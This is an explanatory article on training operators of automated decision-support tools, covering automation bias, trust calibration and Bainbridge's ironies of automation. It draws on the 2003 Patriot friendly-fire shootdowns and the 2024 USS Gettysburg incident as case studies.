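# Training Operators of Complex Automated Decision-Support Tools

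## What decision-support tools leave for the operator to do

An automated decision-support tool classifies, warns, diagnoses or recommends, and leaves a person, the operator, to accept, reject or override its output in live work. Pilots, doctors and missile crews all work with such tools. Although a tool does part of the job, it often increases the training operators need. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on automated air defence, draws on studies of factories and flight decks to argue that this is partly because operators must learn to work both with the automation and without it.

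Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, and its computer classifies the object and shows it on a screen as a track, a symbol that moves as the object moves. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), written for a course at MIT, describes a colour scheme in which green means friendly, amber means unknown and red means hostile. A tactical control officer identifies the track and decides whether to engage it, while an assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. Bertuccelli allowed the crew 10 to 60 seconds to confirm a launch and identify the target.

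The tool displays a colour on the screen, but the officer decides whether to fire and may have information that the computer lacks, for instance that friendly jets are due back along that route. In *Patriot Wars*, looking back on more than 35 years of work with air-defence systems, Hawley (2017) called the computer's engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Operators have to handle those situations themselves, if they have the time and expertise.

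Other tools leave the operator much less room for judgement, or much more. An airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio units that report altitude. It first gives a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look out. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, a command about vertical speed such as "climb". According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, the command typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and the pilot should start responding within 5 seconds. Under *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, as published by the UK CAA, the British aviation regulator, pilots must follow the command even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft. Regulators have therefore made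 nearly all of the judgement in advance. No such rule binds clinicians who use a program to interpret electrocardiograms, the recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They have the trace and the patient's history, and can disagree with the program's interpretation.

### Four tasks that remain

The engineer Thomas Sheridan listed what people still do once a computer runs a process: they monitor it, intervene in it, learn from experience, teach the computer and plan. For training people to use tools that give advice, it is more useful to divide the operator's work into monitoring, judging advice, intervening, and sometimes working without the tool.

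Operators have to monitor the condition of the tool as well as the scene it reports on. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg misidentified and shot down a fighter from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) listed a lack of integrated training between the ship and the group as a contributing cause. A new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat centre, and, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, the new operators did not know that the system which automatically tracks friendly aircraft was malfunctioning. A missing friendly marking means little when the system that supplies the markings is faulty, so an operator who does not know about the fault will misread the screen however carefully he or she watches it. Careful watching is also hard. According to research summarised by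 Hawley and colleagues, even highly motivated people struggle to keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

Judging advice means deciding whether a particular output is right. To do this, the operator needs other evidence to compare it with and some idea of when the tool tends to fail. A doctor who checks a drug reference after a prescribing alert is judging advice, and so is a missile officer who asks another unit about a red track.

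An operator can judge correctly and still fail to intervene. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how, on the morning of the Gettysburg shooting, the strike group's legal officer saw friendly markings on a contact that had earlier been labelled an anti-ship missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread in the following minutes, but nobody gave an order. Understanding the display better does not give an operator the authority or the practised routines needed to intervene.

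Some operators routinely work without the tool. ACAS gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, so every landing includes a stretch without them, and at any height it cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. But operators get less practice at a task the more often the automation does it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote on process control in the 1980s, suspected that automated plants were "riding on the skills" of people who had once run them by hand, and asked where the next generation would get those skills.

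### Approving an action and stopping one

Some tools wait for the operator's approval before acting, while others can act without it. Sheridan arranged the possibilities on a ten-level scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the operator. Aviation researchers use "management by consent" for arrangements in which nothing happens without approval, and "management by exception" for those in which the automation can start an action on its own.

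Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator halts it. The screen and the crew can be the same in both modes, but hesitating in semi-automatic mode lets a possible attacker through, whereas hesitating in automatic mode lets the missile launch, although the crew can still abort it in flight. Automatic mode also gives the crew few points at which to influence the engagement. Hawley regards this as the main problem with Patriot, whose crews shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

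Automatic mode is a form of supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Hawley and his co-authors treat this as a different job from manual control, with its own training needs, and say that automating the process changes the job whether or not the designers intended it. Operators do not always welcome the change. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it kept them in control. They leaned more towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. The survey recorded opinions rather than performance, but it does show that time pressure makes automatic action attractive. Time pressure also leaves less time for anyone to stop a mistake. About 78% of the pilots said that automation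 had surprised them at some point.

How much choice an operator has depends on more than whether the operator or the system carries out the action. In most cockpits, ACAS leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot, who disconnects the autopilot and flies it by hand. This resembles management by consent, except that the rules require the pilot to consent.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without weighing other available evidence. The usual definition comes from aviation research by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, and *Michael is better than Mehmet* has since applied it to software that advises on job applicants. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a medical example, a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular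 heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

Automation bias produces commission errors, in which the operator follows wrong automated advice, and omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the automation did not report it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. In some cases the system gave no alerts, in others it flagged the dangerous medicine, and in the rest it flagged a safe one instead.

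Students missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of cases without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 78% with faulty alerts. The increase of 29 percentage points over working unaided is a better estimate of the omission errors the faulty alerts caused than the full 78%, because many of those students would have missed the danger anyway. Even this increase mixes two effects, because every faulty case combined a missing alert with a false one, and a student who thought the false alert had found the problem may have stopped looking. Commission errors were easier to isolate. Students left out the safe medicine in 64% of cases when a false alert flagged it, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the on-screen drug reference.

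Complacency, a related failing, is checking an automated function less often than its reliability warrants. It differs from automation bias, which concerns how much weight a person gives to advice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable program that, given an unfamiliar kind of case, reports a low risk of cancer with high confidence, and a busy clinician who considers no alternative. People are least likely to catch such an error when the system has a good record, when they are doing several things at once and when they are near the end of a shift. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, traced both failings to how people divide their attention and concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. Other researchers dispute this conclusion about training.

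An operator can also trust a tool too little. In Lyell's experiment, students overrode a correct alert and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8% of cases. The aim is therefore appropriate reliance, which means accepting the tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A student would have shown appropriate reliance by heeding the correct alert and dismissing the false one after checking the drug reference. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this ability. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, an operator who accepts all its advice will also be right 95 times, without judging a single case or catching any of the five errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same objection to counting how often people agree with a system, and found that researchers still have no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance.

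### What training and explanation can supply

Operators need both knowledge and skill, as in training for collision warnings. The UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* divides crew training into five areas, one of which covers the theory of operation and two of which cover responses to the two kinds of advisory. Pilots need to know, for example, that the system depends on transponders, but they also need the skill to start the right manoeuvre within 5 seconds and make it neither too weak nor too violent. As a rule of thumb, dividing 1,000 by the true airspeed in knots gives the change of pitch, in degrees, that takes a level aircraft into a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, which is 4 degrees at 250 knots. A pilot can know this rule and still respond too late. Hawley and his co-authors add a component between knowledge and skill, which they call tactical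 knowledge and which means working out what to do from the facts and the present situation.

Operators receive initial training before they use the tool for real work. Refresher training comes after they qualify and is meant to maintain or restore performance, because people lose skills they do not practise (skill decay). It matters most for tasks the automation normally does, since operators do not practise these in their daily work. Simulators can provide much of the missing practice, but nobody can program them with unforeseen faults.

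Explanations also come in two forms. A global explanation covers how the system works in general. Operators usually get it in training, and it helps them form a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves and why. The theory lessons on ACAS are a global explanation. A local explanation covers why the system gave one particular output, and it usually appears during use. The alerts in the prescribing experiment contained one, giving a general warning about the type of error followed by the details of the case. On an air-defence screen, a note that a track had turned red because it had not answered a friend-or-foe query would also be a local explanation. ACAS offers very little local explanation. The pilot hears a command and sees where the other aircraft is and which vertical speeds to avoid, but is not told why the system chose "climb" over "descend" and has to rely on training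 to understand that choice.

Anyone who prepares operators therefore has to decide what to teach them before they use the tool for real work, and how much explanation to repeat afterwards. The initial training can cover how the tool works, where it fails, how to act on its output, and how to manage without it, and the trainer has to decide how much time to give each. Operators who already understand the system may need a reason beside every output, beside only the unusual ones, or beside none, and each extra line on the screen takes time to read.

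The evidence on these questions is uneven. Theories of human performance suggest what operators need to know, but they don't measure how much teaching it helps. Accident investigations show what trained crews did when lives were at stake, but they start from failures and seldom count the occasions on which the same training worked. Investigators also know the outcome, and Hawley accused one Army board of hindsight bias for this reason. Controlled experiments can show that a particular lesson changed behaviour, though usually with invented tasks and with errors far more frequent than in real work. Trials with users of AI advice can show this too, but their participants are rarely professionals. They were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Studies of explanation can test whether a displayed reason improves decisions, but when participants have had no training,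 the display may simply be teaching them the system for the first time. Retention studies measure how well the skills they test survive a gap in practice, and research on time-critical work shows how much of what they have learned people can use in a few seconds. Laws and training syllabuses establish what authorities require of operators, but not whether it works.

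## Theories of what an operator needs to know

Much of the theory about training people for automated systems goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process industries such as chemical plants and power stations. Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the operator's contribution more important while making the operator less able to provide it. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited the paper by late 2016. He judged that nobody had yet solved the problems Bainbridge described.

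### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with designers who regard people as unreliable and so automate every task they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about supporting. Broadly, the operator has to check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it is not.

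Taking over manual control requires skills that the automation has kept the operator from practising. In studies cited by Bainbridge, experienced plant operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while with inexperienced operators the output swung back and forth around the target. Physical skills of this kind fade without use, so a veteran who now only monitors may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also has to take over at a difficult time, because the process has probably gone wrong and needs unusual actions.

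To deal with an unfamiliar fault, operators have to invent a response from what they know about the process. Bainbridge argues that they gain this knowledge by using it and seeing whether it worked. If they are only taught theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, they will probably understand and remember little of it. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. In manual plants, they would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has had no time to do this and must act on very little information.

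Bainbridge thought that an operator monitoring a computer could not check in real time that it was following its rules correctly, because a computer can make fully specified decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable. If those decisions were automated because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no obvious basis for overruling them.

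Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A system that raises frequent alarms at least gives its operators regular practice in thinking about the process.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is mainly about computers that run a process. Operators of decision-support tools still decide each case, so they keep some of the practice that plant operators lose. But Bainbridge thought that following a computer's advice also weakened skill, because people who do so react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves and get no practice in being "intelligent". For example, a missile officer who approves 50 correct classifications in a row gets practice in approving them but may not have identified any of the tracks independently.

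Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies of plant operators, pilots and memory rather than from a new experiment, and did not estimate how much practice would be enough.

### Procedures, mechanisms and failure conditions

A course can teach operators procedures, a mental model of how the tool works, and the conditions in which it fails. In ACAS training, for example, pilots learn that they must follow the system's commands, that it relies on transponders, and that it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is not working.

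Operators can carry out a well-practised procedure quickly, and instructors can easily test it. Bainbridge thought procedures were useful for failures that leave operators a little time, because responses practised until almost automatic can "buy time" to think. This takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and trainers must understand the system's failures well enough to be sure of covering every category. But procedures cannot cover every event, and plants keep operators partly to fill in the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

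Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, distinguished similarly between two parts of a Patriot crew's job. Setting up the equipment is a fixed sequence of steps, and an instructor can mark each one. In an air battle, several courses of action can lead to the same result, and the right next step depends on what the crew have just seen. A trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still be "clueless", as they put it, about how to fight the battle.

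A mental model of how a tool works helps operators in situations the procedures don't cover. Drawing on the work of Donald Norman, a psychologist who studies how people use equipment, Hawley and colleagues argue that people with a good model can predict the effects of their actions, while those without one follow instructions and cope only until something unexpected happens. A model also makes procedures easier to learn, because people remember a step better when they understand its purpose. If a course doesn't explain how the tool works, trainees will still form a model, and it may be wrong.

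Knowing how a system works does not necessarily make people more careful with it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) taught some users how an AI writing assistant works and others only how to operate it. The first group produced letters with more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that this group trusted the tool too much. Learning how a tool normally works may raise people's confidence without helping them recognize which outputs to doubt.

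If operators know the conditions under which a tool fails, they know which outputs to doubt. When the tool's mechanism is simple, they can work out some of these conditions themselves, as pilots can with the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). With a more complicated tool, somebody has to find the conditions by testing and then teach them to the operators.

### Trust that depends on the situation

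Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. They argue that when a system is too complex to understand completely, trust guides how people use it. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that the system will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is what the person does. An operator may trust a tool but not use it, for instance because switching it on would take too long.

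Lee and See want designers and trainers to aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust. Trainers should teach operators how reliable the system is likely to be, what mechanisms govern its behaviour, what it is for and how the situation affects what it can do. Lee and See assess trust partly by its calibration, which is how well it matches the system's real capability, and partly by its resolution, which is how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a tool about equally when it performs well and when it performs badly has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is right on average.

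In the late 1990s, Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman proposed what they called situation-specific trust. As Hawley and colleagues describe it, operators should learn to recognise when a tool's recommendations are suspect, discount them in those situations, and use the tool with confidence in others.

An invented example shows how much context can matter. Suppose an air-defence tool examines 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. It detects 90% of the hostile tracks and falsely flags 1% of the rest. On average it raises 9 true alarms and 9.9 false ones, so about 48% of its alarms are true. Now suppose the radar picture is cluttered with unwanted echoes from sources such as rain, birds or the ground. The tool still detects 90% of the hostile tracks but falsely flags 5% of the rest. It now averages 9 true alarms and 49.5 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are true.

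| Invented example, per 1,000 tracks | Clear conditions | Clutter |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | 9.9 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 48% | 15% |
| Hostile tracks among those not flagged | about 1 in 980 | about 1 in 940 |
| Tracks classified correctly | 98.9% | 95.0% |

If *p* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are true is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, because it applies to so many harmless tracks.

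An instructor could correctly tell trainees that this tool is at least 95% accurate, but trainees could easily take that to mean that 95% of its alarms are true. In clutter, about 17 in 20 alarms are false. Most of the tool's accuracy comes from not flagging harmless tracks. A tool that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of the tracks correctly and miss every hostile one.

Telling operators the average share of true alarms would not be much better. If half of all tracks appeared in clear conditions and half in clutter, about 23% of alarms would be true overall, which is too low for clear conditions and too high for clutter. Teaching operators to trust the tool less in clutter is also too crude. They should doubt its alarms more there, but they have almost no reason to doubt it more when it doesn't flag a track, since the chance that an unflagged track is hostile barely changes.

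Trainees also form an impression of a tool's reliability from their exercises. If an exercise designer made half of the tracks hostile to keep a crew busy, about 95% of this tool's alarms would be true, even in clutter. The crew would learn that alarms are nearly always right, and would then go on duty where 15% of alarms are true. Hawley and colleagues endorse the view that in this kind of training "the scenario is the curriculum", so the proportion of hostile tracks is part of what a crew learns.

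Rules of thumb about reliability can mislead in the same way. Hawley and colleagues cite research by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder, who concluded that automation less than 75% reliable is worse than none, but that people can manage imperfect automation if they know beforehand how and why it fails. The invented tool's overall accuracy is well above 75%, even in clutter. Whether it is worth having there depends on the consequences of a false alarm, which could be a few seconds of checking or a missile fired at an airliner.

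It is less clear whether operators can use such knowledge. Hawley and colleagues doubted that even well-prepared crews could make the judgements required for situation-specific trust. In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) told some air traffic controllers that a tool for spotting conflicts between aircraft would be less reliable when certain aircraft left their flight plans. These controllers trusted the tool less in those situations, but they performed no better overall and were generally more likely to accept its judgements without question. Lee and See's distinction applies here, because the briefing changed the controllers' trust without making them more sceptical in practice.

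### Learning from a tool that filters information

The argument so far has assumed that operators can become experts while using the tool, but the psychologist Gary Klein argued in 2003 that "smart" technology can prevent this. As Hawley and colleagues present it, his argument concerns tools that filter information before people see it. Experts decide well because they have learned to connect sets of cues with the patterns they indicate. A filter can hide those cues from experts and keep novices from seeing them often enough to learn the connections. People who only receive conclusions also tend to become passive, so they stop searching for information themselves and are reluctant to work around problems.

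A trainee who attends only to the red, amber and green symbols on an air-defence screen may never learn how the height, speed and heading of an airliner differ from those of an attacking aircraft. Without that knowledge, the trainee cannot use the flight data to check whether a symbol's colour is right.

Bainbridge had raised a similar possibility 20 years earlier. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have to think about its meaning. An operator whose display is so clear that it takes no thought may react quickly but learn little about the process behind it. Bainbridge offered this as speculation, and Klein's argument is also a theory about learning that doesn't estimate how much filtering reduces expertise. An obvious reply to both is that designers filter information because people cannot take it all in, and a novice facing an unfiltered screen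 might learn nothing either.

If filtering does slow learning, trainees might do better to first learn the task without the tool. Hawley and colleagues left this as an open research question, although they thought existing results suggested that automation might interfere with learning. With manual equipment, people can start with simple situations and work up to complex ones. Automated equipment often doesn't allow this gradual progression, and sometimes a beginner cannot take part in the control process at all. Practice on the real system may therefore be poor training, even if it is realistic.

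Starting without the tool also has drawbacks. Hawley and colleagues quote Norman's estimate that expertise in any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. In a course of fixed length, practicing the manual task leaves less time to learn in which situations the tool fails. People who have learned to do a job by hand may also not want the tool. In *Training People to Use Automation*, a US Army Research Institute paper, Barnett observes that people with long manual experience may feel confident in their own ability and less sure that the automation can do the job as well.

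Barnett recommends a four-phase course that begins with the tool. Instructors first show trainees that the automation can save them difficult or tedious work, and then teach them to use more of its functions. They introduce its limits and common failures only in the third phase, with hands-on practice. The last phase maintains skills, especially those that people seldom use or easily forget. Instructors should "definitely avoid" showing failures in the first phase, but they should not exaggerate the system's reliability.

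The proposed course uses this order because some people avoid automation, and problems with a tool reinforce that choice, whereas finding it useful may change their minds. Barnett describes a military commander who had only rudimentary training on a digital command system and was not confident in his ability to use it. He relied on paper maps until his unit travelled beyond the area they covered. The system had maps of the whole area, and the experience motivated him to use it. Avoidance matters most where people can choose whether to use a tool. Patriot crews cannot, and for them the bigger danger may be a habit of accepting whatever the system recommends. Barnett also warns that people who train on a system that always works may become complacent, yet the course has them train on such a system for two phases. The paper suggests this order but does not test it.

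Trainers could combine the two approaches by using a simulator that hides the tool's classification until the trainee has classified the track, and then shows both. Trainees would practise reading the raw information and learn when the tool tends to be right. This would do less to teach them to work under the tool's influence, because on duty its answer usually appears first.

### What a syllabus cannot contain

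Simulators cannot include unforeseen faults, and engineers can predict some other faults without knowing their effects. Bainbridge therefore thought that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Trainers can stage rare events that the trainees do not know about. She wrote that nobody can teach operators about unknown properties of a system, but "they can be taught to practise solving problems within the known information".

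Staged surprises become less useful with repetition, however, a point Hawley and colleagues take from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher whose work on operators influenced Bainbridge. Once an abnormal event has entered the training programme, repetition makes it routine. Crews come to see it as an isolated fault that somebody has dealt with, when it should have prepared them for a class of faults. Adding last year's accident to this year's simulator exercise may therefore teach crews little beyond how to handle that accident.

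A list of failure conditions is also limited to what somebody thought to test. In the invented example, an instructor could teach the 15% figure only after someone had run the tool in clutter and counted the false alarms. If an enemy used a new kind of jamming, the crew would have no figure for it. They might also have trouble noticing the change if the screen looked the same as usual.

Machine learning also makes the mechanism harder to teach. An instructor can explain a written rule, such as one that flags any fast, low track that does not answer a friend-or-foe query. But a learned model's behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical settings, which a computer has adjusted to fit past examples, and there may be no compact logic behind its outputs to explain. Writing about decision-support tools in general, de Visser, Cohen and colleagues (2014) noted in *A design methodology for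 trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* that operators find it harder to verify and understand how these tools reach their decisions as the algorithms become more advanced. They responded by designing visual cues to help operators judge how far to trust the system.

Even when trainers cannot fully explain how a learned model works, they can teach what information it uses, what kinds of examples it learned from and how well it performed in tests under different conditions. A pilot who knows that ACAS depends on transponders can predict a failure they have never seen or heard of, but an operator who knows only a model's test results has much weaker grounds for predicting what it will do in an untested situation.

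## What accident investigations found about training

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operational tests showed that Patriot's computer sometimes put aircraft in the wrong category. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, reports that developers did not fully fix this fault and that the crews' courses and written procedures did not cover it. Crews went to war believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. They shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen.

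### Two Patriot shootings in 2003

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none ended in a shooting. Hawley recalls that the Army was very pleased with the system afterward. The Army then staffed its Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training.

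The first aircraft lost in 2003 was a British Tornado. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed a crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

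This arrangement was in force when radio interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director, who oversaw several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting had kept them from firing. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared its supposed target, it switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there.

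Hawley's accounts of this second shooting differ. In 2007 he wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, while in 2017 he described a false track with no object behind it. If the earlier account is right, teaching operators that Patriot can mistake a jet for a missile would have prepared both the crew that shot down the Tornado and the crew that shot down the F/A-18. If the later one is right, the second crew needed to know that interference can make Patriot display a missile where there is no object at all.

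The order to bring the launchers to ready also shows how hard it is to decide what training would prevent such an error. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Practice could have made the link between launcher status and firing harder to forget, but a director who is wrong about the current mode needs a display or a report that shows the correct one. Units had improvised the standby arrangement during the war, so trainees could not have practiced it beforehand. Someone who understood how automatic mode worked might still have foreseen what the order would do, which is a reason to teach how the system works as well as the procedure.

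After the second shooting, the Air Force no longer let the Patriot units fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and the units launched no more missiles in that war.

### Drills and unquestioning trust

An Army board of inquiry, the Army Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board all criticised the crews' training. The Army board's reports and the full Defense Science Board report are secret. Much of what the public knows about them comes from extracts published by Hawley, who led the laboratory's work and had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992.

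The Army board objected that training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. It also criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" among the system's developers and users.

Laboratory staff spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the board's documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. They found that units treated success in drills as proof that a soldier was ready to join an operational crew. Units relied largely on drills even to teach air battles. Hawley described a prevailing culture that encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

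On this account, the crews did what their training had taught them, so more of the same training might have strengthened the habit that led to the shootings. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley explained that the team had deliberately asked for more "expertise" rather than more training. He meant the ability to think critically about a developing situation, which takes job-focused practice, mentoring and time.

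The laboratory called the crews' behaviour automation bias, but its evidence for this is indirect. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the work, wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached a point where such shootings were almost inevitable. The team therefore looked for broad causes instead of reconstructing the operators' actions step by step. A crew that accepts a classification in under 10 seconds may be trusting the computer too much, or may have no time to check it.

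In November 2004 the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more awareness and control of engagements, and training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". In 2006 Hawley and colleagues criticized more ordinary problems, including poorly defined performance standards, too little feedback, and simulator training with too much free play and too little deliberate practice, which means repeated work on particular skills with correction.

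Some of the blame lay with earlier decisions. Patriot's developers had assumed that operators would make up for the known classification errors, but nobody had tested whether they could. Hawley reviewed 20 years of assessments and found that officials had often dismissed signs of trouble as isolated training issues for someone to fix later, and most were never fixed. The assessments also didn't mention that the cruiser Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, although other specialists had discussed the incident widely.

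### What the Army changed

The Army changed the equipment and the courses. A new setting called Weapon Safe replaced the improvised use of standby. When it is on, Patriot cannot fire at a track until an operator consents. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to their exercises and taught trainees to query the system for evidence that supports or contradicts its classification. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right.

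New equipment did not remove the need for training. According to Armed Forces Journal, the laboratory team was mildly surprised to find that each design change altered the crews' procedures and so gave them more to learn.

The team also worked with the Air Defense School on a demonstration course built around deliberate practice. Soldiers from an operational unit trained on stand-alone simulators, with experienced Patriot operators as instructors. Hawley reported that the training worked well and was well received, but he gave no scores and mentioned no comparison group that took the usual course. Units were later able to acquire the simulators, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team had considered the most important part.

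Results from a 2006 test of new Patriot software were less encouraging. In the months before the test, the unit completed its scheduled training but did not meet its performance objectives. Hawley reported that during the test, the same problems persisted: the system dropped or mismatched tracks, the network lost connections, and crews engaged friendly aircraft far too often. Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The Pentagon's director of operational testing later reached the same conclusion about another upgrade.

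According to Hawley, the Army had still not substantially lengthened the training of individuals or units by 2017. Most changes were additions to old courses, and routine postings moved soldiers to new jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when crews met situations they had not trained for. This fits Rasmussen's warning that once an accident is added to the exercises, it becomes one more routine, although Hawley gave no error rates for familiar and unfamiliar events.

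His faith in training had weakened too. He still wanted longer, hands-on courses with "tough cases", but he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. If he is right, better courses can make these shootings rarer, but the Army also has to decide more carefully when to use automatic mode.

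### USS Gettysburg in 2024

The crew of the Gettysburg had a different false belief. They thought their identification equipment was working.

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, jets from the carrier Harry S. Truman were returning from a mission during an attack by Houthi forces in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook two of them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation report a year later, and the account below relies on the unredacted parts.

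Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which queries an aircraft's transponder, had also failed repeatedly. It sometimes displayed outdated information or did not match its results with tracks from the ship's other sensors. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and that a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble. A Navy official said the IFF problem also affected other ships.

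Investigators referred to an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. A hypothetical example shows why this belief was dangerous. Suppose 20 friendly aircraft and 5 enemy missiles are near a ship. If the IFF system is working and marks 98% of the friendly aircraft, an average of 0.4 will be unmarked, so only about 7% of the unmarked contacts will be friendly. If a fault causes the system to mark only half of the friendly aircraft, 10 will be unmarked, and 67% of the unmarked contacts will be friendly.

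A course can teach operators how much to infer from a missing mark in each condition and to ask about faults when they take over a watch, but it cannot tell them which equipment is broken on a given night. The Gettysburg's new watch needed that information from the previous one, and sailors had not properly reported the faults up the chain of command either.

Command failures added to the confusion. The night's air-defence plan did not reach every unit involved, and the Gettysburg took no part in planning the strikes. After the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Investigators judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). They found that he had lost track of the situation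 and that his team could not help him recover. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the strike group's poor equipment and limited proficiency.

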